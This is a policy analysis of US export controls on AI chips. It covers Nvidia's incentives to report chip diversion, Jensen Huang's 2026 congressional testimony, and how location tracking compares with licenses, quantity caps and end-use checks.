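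Two House committee chairmen have accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" about national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in his December 1 testimony. The accusation is political criticism, not a legal finding, and failing to recall something in 2026 doesn't establish what he believed, or avoided learning, when Nvidia sold the chips.

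Export law also doesn't generally require a company that learns of a customer's smuggling to report it to BIS. The company has to stop supplying the scheme, but it can do that by dropping the customer. This removes much of the company's legal risk but does little for enforcement, because the customer can go to a reseller the next week.

### What a chipmaker gains and loses by reporting

The most obvious cost of reporting is the lost sale. Suppose a customer has ordered another 1,000 B200s for $50 million, and Nvidia would receive $40 million of that, including $25 million in profit. If Nvidia ships the chips knowing that the customer will divert them, the maximum civil penalty is about $80 million, twice the value of its sale. Shipping is profitable in expectation only if the chance of that penalty is below 25/80, or about 31%.

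But if another customer would take the same chips at the same price, Nvidia loses nothing by refusing the order. This is often true when chips are scarce, as they have been for much of the AI boom. Nvidia would be more tempted to ignore an alert if there were a glut of chips.

The political damage from reporting may be larger. BIS has already identified five countries as having a higher risk of diversion, and another confirmed case in Malaysia could justify tighter rules for every customer there. Richard Rudometkin of the server company International Computer Concepts told Martin that the November rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", and that his honest Malaysian customers now face more compliance requirements. A chipmaker that searches thoroughly and reports 20 cases could also seem worse than a competitor that doesn't search and reports none.

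A company that has publicly denied smuggling has a further reason not to report it, because the report would contradict the denial. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Warren accused Huang of misleading investors as well as the public, and warned that violations of export and securities laws could have serious consequences.

Tracking can also make foreign buyers distrust a chipmaker. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking functions in its H20 chips, and Transformer reports that the American tracking bill seems to have fueled their concerns. At the time, endorsing tracking could have cost Nvidia sales in China. Nvidia has less to lose there now. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), it has told investors that it is not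 forecasting any data center revenue from China. But the House committee's guide to the transcript says Huang testified that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, so he may still hope to win the market back.

Chipmakers also have good reasons to report. BIS announced in 2023 that it would treat deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and would give companies credit for tips about others that led to enforcement. Customers may accept monitoring if it gets their licenses approved faster. A chipmaker may also want to prevent stricter rules. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with the license verified before the chip could connect. A monthly location check is less restrictive, so Nvidia has an interest in showing that such checks work.

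These incentives depend on whether companies expect the government to punish them. The Justice Department and Nvidia's board are investigating, and Nvidia denies allowing anyone to evade the controls. The Straits Times reports that President Trump has said he would be willing to pardon Huang if needed, though he did not expect it to be necessary. A pardon for Huang would not protect the company from civil penalties, but the offer could make executives at other companies less worried about being punished personally.

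### Huang's changing statements

On a trip to Taiwan in May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers. Huang may have meant that Nvidia itself had no proof, but his statement was much broader.

Lawmakers say Jensen Huang abandoned this position under oath on December 1, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Asked repeatedly whether he stood by his earlier remarks, he pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted". The committee's guide to the transcript, released on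 December 4, places the exchange on pages 14 to 16 and says he finally admitted there was evidence of smuggling.

These summaries come from his critics, and the earliest describes less than a full retraction. Huang was clearer in his public testimony to the Senate on December 3: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that Nvidia sells to computer makers, whose machines then go to data centers and cloud companies, and that there are "sources of leakages" along the way (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*).

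Huang did not concede that Megaspeed was one of those leaks. When Warren challenged his earlier statements, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He was more careful in writing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, but acknowledged that recent media reports raised more questions. One of those reports, from Bloomberg, said Blackwell chips had reached a Chinese data center with ties to the company.

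### What Nvidia did when it became suspicious

Nvidia's actions are better evidence than its statements. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting Megaspeed's data centers and getting the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Such reluctance is an obvious warning sign, and Nvidia deserves some credit for acting on it.

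It is unclear whether Nvidia also told BIS about the boxes, or how quickly. Commerce had asked for Nvidia's sales records the month before, so the government was already investigating. No smuggling case is publicly known to have started with a report from Nvidia, though BIS would have good reason to keep such a tip secret.

The House committee says that on December 1 Huang could not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later he told the Senate about the boxes. He may have checked the facts in between, but a company that has to report diversion needs written records of what its inspectors saw and whom it told.

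Nvidia's inspections may also have been less thorough than Huang implied. Warren said Huang had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, but Nvidia had reportedly seen only a few thousand of Megaspeed's tens of thousands of Blackwell chips. These accounts conflict unless Huang was talking about an earlier date or a smaller group of chips.

According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling. Nvidia responds that a global team vets its sales and looks for red flags, and that Huang believes the company has never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. But this defense depends on what Nvidia believed, so a company with poor checks could truthfully say the same thing.

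Chipmakers' checks can work, as they did with the abandoned order for 750 servers. But it's unclear from the public account whether anyone told BIS when the chipmaker failed to verify the buyer. Prosecutors filed complaints about 26 months later.

Whether a chipmaker reports diversion also depends partly on who inside the company makes the decision. According to the House committee, Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance, customer due diligence and dealing with the government. A general counsel also has to limit the company's liability, which can conflict with telling BIS about a suspicious customer. Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board, and has set up a board committee to oversee export controls.

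The direct line to the board could be useful if a chief executive has a personal interest in a customer. The compliance officer should be able to report that customer to BIS without the chief executive's approval.

### The feasibility dispute

Chipmakers could also avoid reporting diversion by arguing that they can't detect it. Transformer reports that in July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a full feasibility review first. The association, whose members include Nvidia, still called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

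Foster says that in private technical discussions, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it. This is only Foster's side, and he wants the bill to pass.

Nvidia's later actions mostly support him. The company announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement 17 days after Newsroom America relayed his account. Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, as cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang's House interview, which suggests that political pressure had changed its incentives more than any technical breakthrough had.

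The association could still be partly right. Estimating where a cooperative customer's chips are is much easier than designing a check that works in every data center and withstands a determined smuggler. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack built-in signing keys like Nvidia's.

Cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle to tracking for Nvidia. Transformer cites research by IAPS suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out, and an estimate that the work could take as little as six months. Redesigning the chips would take two to three years, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's documentation shows that the keys needed for tracking are already in its processors.

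Nvidia's treatment of the H100 is more troubling. Its own software offers no signed proof of identity for that chip, although Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s using servers in Google's cloud. There may be practical reasons, such as extra setup work for customers. But the H100 and its close relative the H200 appear in most of the alleged smuggling cases. By choosing which models to check, a chipmaker influences how much diversion it finds.

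### Relying less on the chipmaker's word

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Several kinds of oversight are possible for chip tracking.

| Design | How it would work | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
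|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government access | BIS receives each result when the chipmaker does | The chipmaker withholds bad results | Foreign buyers may object, and BIS has more data to read |
| Independent operator | An outside body runs the trusted servers | The chipmaker decides which results count | The operator still needs the chipmaker's list of chips and keys |
| Audits with test cases | BIS stages diversions and counts how many the chipmaker reports | The chipmaker doesn't look, or reports selectively | Realistic tests take chips, money and time |
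| Reporting deadline | The chipmaker must report within a set number of days | The chipmaker delays | Companies may dispute when the clock started |
| Safe harbor | The law limits a chipmaker's liability for reporting in good faith | The chipmaker fears lawsuits or penalties | A late reporter could use it to escape blame |

Giving BIS direct access to the results would remove most of the chipmaker's discretion over what to report. Under Nvidia's current plan, BIS might not learn about a missing shipment until it next audits the customer. Sending BIS each result would take little extra work, since the data already exists. To reassure foreign buyers, BIS could receive only the site, the number of chips and whether they passed, and ask for more detail if a large group failed.

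An independent operator might be more acceptable abroad, and could keep a copy of the results that no one at the chipmaker could delete. Deletion is a practical concern, since Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its records and the House committee's guide to the transcript says Huang routinely deletes his messages. But even an independent operator would miss chips that Nvidia left off its list. To find them, BIS could compare the list with the number of chips Nvidia's manufacturer delivered and with the serial numbers in server makers' shipping records.

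BIS could test whether the chipmaker is looking for diversion and reporting it by buying servers through an ordinary-looking company, declaring a site for them and then taking them offline. A chipmaker that reported only half of such cases would have about a 0.1% chance of reporting all ten in a set of ten tests. One that reported 90% of them would have a 35% chance of reporting all ten, but only about a 4% chance of reporting all 30 in a set of 30.

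These tests would mostly involve new, small customers, though, and a chipmaker may be more lenient with its best customers. BIS could also test for this by asking a large, honest cloud company to take 1,000 chips offline for a month without telling Nvidia.

A reporting deadline should start with an event that a computer records, such as a missed check. If it starts when the company "knows" about diversion, the company can delay its report by not investigating. The deadline should also be short, given the three-week rush of shipments alleged in the Supermicro case. A chipmaker could automatically notify BIS within two days when more than 100 chips at one site stop responding, then have a month to explain why.

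A safe harbor should protect a chipmaker from a lawsuit by a customer it wrongly suspected, and perhaps reduce the penalty for past sales that it discloses. It shouldn't cover sales to a customer after the chipmaker has reported them, because then a company could report every doubtful customer and keep supplying them all.

If BIS could have only two of these designs, direct access and test cases would probably be the best pair. Direct access keeps the chipmaker from hiding a result, and test cases let BIS find out if the chipmaker has stopped producing useful results.

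### Companies that sell location checks

An independent operator would have its own interests. Startups such as Lucid Computing sell location checks, and a legal mandate would guarantee them a market. They have a reason to overstate the scale of smuggling and the accuracy of their products, just as Nvidia has had a reason to understate the smuggling. BIS should therefore test the products' accuracy before relying on them.

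Once a mandate exists, the larger risk is that operators become too lenient. If data centers choose and pay their own operator, an operator that raises many alerts will lose customers to one that raises few.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-Telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. BIS could similarly assign operators to data centers and pay them from a fund that chipmakers contribute to.

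### Reporting too much

A chipmaker that faces large penalties for missing a case may instead report everything. Suppose filing a report costs $500 and failing to report a real case costs $10 million. The chipmaker then saves money on average by filing whenever the chance of diversion is above 1 in 20,000. Almost every silent chip would exceed that threshold, including most of the broken ones.

In banking, most mandatory reports of suspected crime seem to be low priorities for law enforcement. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. They generally have 30 days to file, the law protects them from lawsuits over the report, and they may not tell the customer about it. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 institutions, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts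 and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, because the institute represents large banks, which have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and because investigators also search old reports when they open new cases.

The economist Előd Takáts explained the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If a bank reports every transaction, investigators can no more tell which ones to examine than if it had reported none. In his model, higher penalties for failing to report can make the reports less useful by leading banks to report more. He suggests lower penalties, or even charging banks a fee for each report.

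A reporting fee seems risky for chips, because chipmakers already have reasons not to report diversion. BIS could instead require a chipmaker to rank the sites it reports by how likely diversion is, and to give its reasons for the top few dozen. BIS could then inspect some of the top sites and a random sample of the rest, and score the ranking against what it finds. A chipmaker that reported everything to protect itself would score badly, and so would one that ranked a favored customer's empty data center near the bottom.

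The banks' secrecy rule would be harder to apply to chipmakers, because a chipmaker usually has to ask an owner why its chips are silent. But the chipmaker could send every owner of silent chips the same routine question, without revealing which owners it had already reported to BIS.

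## How does tracking compare with licenses, caps and end-use checks?

Tracking mostly reveals problems after a seller has delivered the chips. BIS can act earlier by requiring a license for each sale, limiting how many chips a country may buy, or attaching conditions to its approval. It can also send an officer to the site before or after delivery.

### Licenses for five countries

The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS decides case by case, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are easy to justify from the court records, since most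 of the alleged smuggling went through them, but the reason for including Brazil is less obvious.

If the license requirement had existed in 2024, Supermicro would have needed BIS's approval before sending Company-1 its first server. An honest seller can't ship without a license, even if the buyer has convinced it that the sale is legitimate. But BIS would have judged the application largely on documents, and the conspirators allegedly produced false leases when Supermicro asked for proof. A license requirement also works only if the exporter applies. The Houston network described its chips as "adapters" in export filings, so it would probably have ignored the new rule too.

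An exporter doesn't need a license if the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. This exempts sales to the large American cloud companies, which BIS can easily penalize at home. But ALX, Janford and Hao Global were also American companies, and a similar company could try to use the exclusion by claiming to be opening its own data center in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering "qualifying" companies, so BIS may be able to deny it to some of them. Location checks could be particularly useful at these sites, because no licensing officer would have reviewed the sale.

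The license requirement could be expensive for lawful buyers. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of its total approved investment, according to Mustaffa. A property consultant told him that investors hadn't left but had become more selective, and that projects with no clear way to comply could struggle to get funding. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for better guidance. Under a 1995 executive order, US agencies normally have up to 90 days to resolve a license application or escalate it. If an honest company had to wait that long for 1,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, it would lose about $4.3 million in revenue. Some applicants may wait longer because BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff.

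Malaysia has required its own permits for US AI chips that leave or pass through the country since July 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the trade ministry was still checking in November 2026 whether chips imported by Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, had later left lawfully. A permit system records the exports the government approved, but not the chips that left without a permit.

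### Caps on quantity

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the computing power that most countries could import. BIS never enforced it and rescinded most of it in November 2026. About 18 close allies would have had no cap, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained under stricter controls. Each of the remaining countries could have imported up to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that BIS had approved in advance could have gotten much more.

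A cap limits how much computing power can be diverted even if every other check fails. More than half of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells. If those were all B200s, their total TPP was about 2.4 billion, roughly one and a half times what Malaysia and Indonesia together could have imported in three years under the cap. Unless BIS had given Megaspeed special approval, the cap would have stopped much of this trade without anyone having to find out where the chips went.

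But small orders didn't count toward the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. So thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year allowance. To prevent this, BIS would have had to find out which companies had the same owner.

A cap also hurts honest buyers, because once a country has used up its allowance, a hospital group is refused just as a smuggler is. A cap therefore makes most sense if the government can't tell good buyers from bad ones, or if it wants to limit a country's computing power for other reasons.

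### Conditions on H200 sales to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200 does not because its TPP is more than twice as high.

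An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The chips must pass independent testing in the United States before export. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from another country.
- The exporter must certify that there is enough supply for US customers. Total shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed 50% of the volume made for the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026).
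- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and there must be safeguards on remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains.

BIS can verify the test results before the chips leave, but the buyer's promises are much harder to check because BIS needs Beijing's permission to visit a company in China. The agency's leaders also affect how strict the review is. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

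H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The delay was partly because Beijing requires its own import licenses. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in a single quarter before stopping. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why it stopped.

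Licensed sales of $2.4 billion would amount to about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 averages about 70,000 chips a quarter, so licensed sales may briefly have been about as large as smuggling. To distinguish licensed chips from smuggled ones, a registry would need to record each chip's license as well as its owner.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Periodic location checks could help enforce this requirement by providing evidence that those chips had stayed outside the mainland. The evidence would be weaker than for newer chips, because Nvidia's current software can't get signed replies from the H200.

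### Approving a data center in advance

BIS can also approve a buyer as a validated end user, which lets the buyer receive many shipments without separate licenses. BIS opened this program to data centers in the fall of 2024. An applicant has to describe its security, ownership and customers, and let US officials inspect the site.

This puts most of the work at the start. An honest operator may spend months on the application but can then expand quickly. The main risk is that a legitimate site later gets a new owner or new customers, or that its operator's intentions change. BIS would have to rely on company reports and follow-up inspections to notice these changes, though location checks could at least show whether the chips were still there.

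### What can an end-use check establish?

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. A pre-license check tests whether a proposed buyer is real, and a post-shipment check tests whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as declared.

A pre-license check is a good way to expose a false buyer. An officer can see whether there is a building with enough power and cooling, and whether the staff know anything about running servers. A shell company would find these harder to fake than a lease. A post-shipment check can reveal that servers are missing whether or not they were ever online, and an officer may notice things that no automated system was designed to detect, such as the sealed crates that inspectors reportedly found at a Megaspeed site.

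However, an operator who knows the date of a visit can stage the site, as the Supermicro conspirators allegedly did. An operator with two sites could also show the same 300 servers at both if the visits were a week apart and the officer didn't record the chips' identities. And finding an empty rack doesn't establish where its servers went.

Visits are also infrequent. If BIS made surprise visits to a site once a year on average, it would take about a year on average to discover that the chips had gone. With monthly location checks, there would be a missed reply within a month, though it might have an innocent explanation.

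An end-use check can lead to export restrictions even if the host government blocks it. Since 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to it, if the government prevents a check for 60 days. If the government keeps blocking the check for another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

### The measures side by side

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on the rules and cases above.

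| Measure | When it acts | How a smuggler could get around it | Cost to lawful trade | Cost to government | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country license | Before export or resale | Use false documents, or never apply | High | High: staff review each application | Weeks or months before shipment |
| Quantity cap | Before export | Split orders among shell companies | High once the cap is reached | Low, if there is a reliable count | Immediate |
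| License conditions | Before export and during use | Make promises and break them | Moderate | Moderate, but high if BIS checks them | Months to get approval; breaches may never surface |
| Validated end user | Before a series of shipments | Behave well until approved | High at first, then low | High at first, then moderate | Months, then no wait |
| End-use check | Before or after delivery | Stage the site | Low | High per site | A day, but visits may be a year apart |
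| Registry | At each recorded sale | Make false entries or report nothing | Low | Low to moderate | Days |
| Location check | After installation | Keep the chips offline | Low, unless false alerts delay orders | Low to run, higher to follow up | Up to 90 days at first, then monthly |

Licenses and caps can prevent diversion, but much of the burden falls on lawful buyers. Tracking burdens them less but usually reveals diversion only after the first chips have been diverted.

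### Which measure works on which scheme?

Against a false buyer, a license with a pre-license check would be the best measure, because it could stop the sale before any chips left. When the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai buyer in the abandoned order for 750 servers, it failed, and a BIS officer could have run the same check. A license works less well if an American shell company buys the chips at home and exports them under a false label, as in the Houston case, because nobody applies for one. A registry that covers domestic sales has a better chance of flagging that buyer. A location check would help only with later orders.

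Location checks are the most useful measure against a real data center that sends its chips on to China. A licensing officer could investigate such a buyer thoroughly and still approve the sale, since the building, the power supply and perhaps even the first customers would be real. Suppose the data center runs 2,000 chips for three months and then sends 1,500 to China. Those 1,500 chips would miss their next monthly check, giving an officer a good reason to visit immediately. With only annual visits, the move might go unnoticed for most of a year, and a registry alone probably wouldn't reveal it.

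Tracking would reveal almost nothing when a real data center rents to a restricted company. A licensing officer can ask who the customers are, including under the November rule's separate control on remote access, and a validated end user must disclose its customers. But both checks depend on honest answers.

A cap on a country's chip imports would work even if buyers gave false answers about who would use the chips. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia had a total TPP of about 1.3 billion, above the country's whole allowance of 790 million under the AI Diffusion Rule. Nobody could have imported that many chips without special approval. But the cap would also have blocked a cluster of the same size for Malaysian universities.

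### Combining tracking with the other measures

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, so governments should use several layers. It proposes limits on training compute, cloud access and the use of finished models, but the same argument could apply to chip diversion.

A second check adds more to licensing when it relies on different evidence. Suppose licensing officers catch half of all fraudulent buyers, and a registry would also catch half. Together they catch 75% if their mistakes are unrelated, but may catch little more than half if both rely on the same forged lease. A signed reply from a chip or a surprise visit is harder to defeat with the documents that got the buyer its license, so adding either one should help more than adding another paperwork check.

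BIS could require location data now, without waiting for the Chip Security Act, since it can attach conditions to the licenses it grants. For example, it could license 500 B200s for a Malaysian data center on the condition that the chips reply to a location check every month, and refuse to license the next order if any stop replying without a good explanation. BIS wouldn't have to prove that those chips were in China. The condition wouldn't apply to American-owned sites covered by the exclusion, but BIS could add location data to the reports that exporters to those sites already have to file.

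Random visits and a registry are also more useful together. An officer who finds 400 servers at a site can't tell whether any are missing without a registry of how many should be there. The officer's count also tests whether the registry is accurate. Rehman compares this to nuclear inspections, which include both scheduled and unscheduled visits. BIS should choose some sites at random to learn how accurate the registry is overall.

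Enforcing a cap requires counting chips. For the H200, someone has to compare total shipments to China with the volume made for US customers, which Nvidia can do for its own licensed sales. A cap on each country is harder to enforce because chips pass through resellers and some move on to other countries. A registry would let BIS count each chip once and group buyers by owner. Smuggled chips would still be missing from China's total, so a cap based on the registry would limit only the lawful supply.

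### Would tracking lead to looser licensing?

CSIS proposes that companies that voluntarily verify their end users should get US technology under streamlined conditions. The reasoning is that BIS has to be cautious now because it learns so little after a sale. If BIS could see that chips had stayed where they should, it could safely approve more sales, faster.

Releasing chips in stages could save honest buyers millions of dollars. Suppose an honest Malaysian company orders 4,000 chips. If BIS takes 90 days to review the whole order, the company loses about $17 million in rent at $2 an hour per chip. BIS could instead release 1,000 chips immediately, then another 1,000 each month as long as the earlier ones kept replying. That would cost the company about $9 million, ignoring the time it takes to install the chips. A dishonest company could divert the first 1,000, but it would not receive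 the other 3,000. The scheme is weakest after the last delivery, when a company that wants no more chips has little reason to keep the ones it has online.

Critics could reasonably object that the government would add tracking without removing the licenses. Recent events mostly support this objection. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for neoclouds two weeks after BIS announced the five-country license requirement, and BIS did not relax its requirement in return. Congressional leaders have reportedly put the Chip Security Act in the same defense bill as new limits on chip sales. According to CSIS, the Act's original version let the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to export rules based on how well companies complied, but that power did not commit the government to loosening the rules.

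Officials also have a stronger incentive to add controls than to remove them. If BIS speeds up approvals and a buyer diverts 5,000 chips, Congress will want to know who approved the sale. Delaying 50 honest buyers draws less scrutiny because the harm is spread among companies that most members of Congress don't know.

The H200 policy is a partial counterexample, because BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in exchange for testing and customer screening. But it probably did so mainly because President Trump wanted to allow the sales, and sales were large in only one quarter. Companies also can't be sure that better access will last. In August 2025, BIS gave 120 days' notice that it would end the validated end-user status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China.

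Tracking therefore probably won't loosen licensing unless what companies get in return is written into the rule. The five-country rule already exempts American-owned companies if the exporter files reports. BIS could offer a similar exemption to a Malaysian or Singaporean company that passes an initial inspection, keeps its chips responding to location checks and accepts surprise visits. BIS should keep the separate license requirement for remote access. Companies can propose the exemption during the rule's public comment period.
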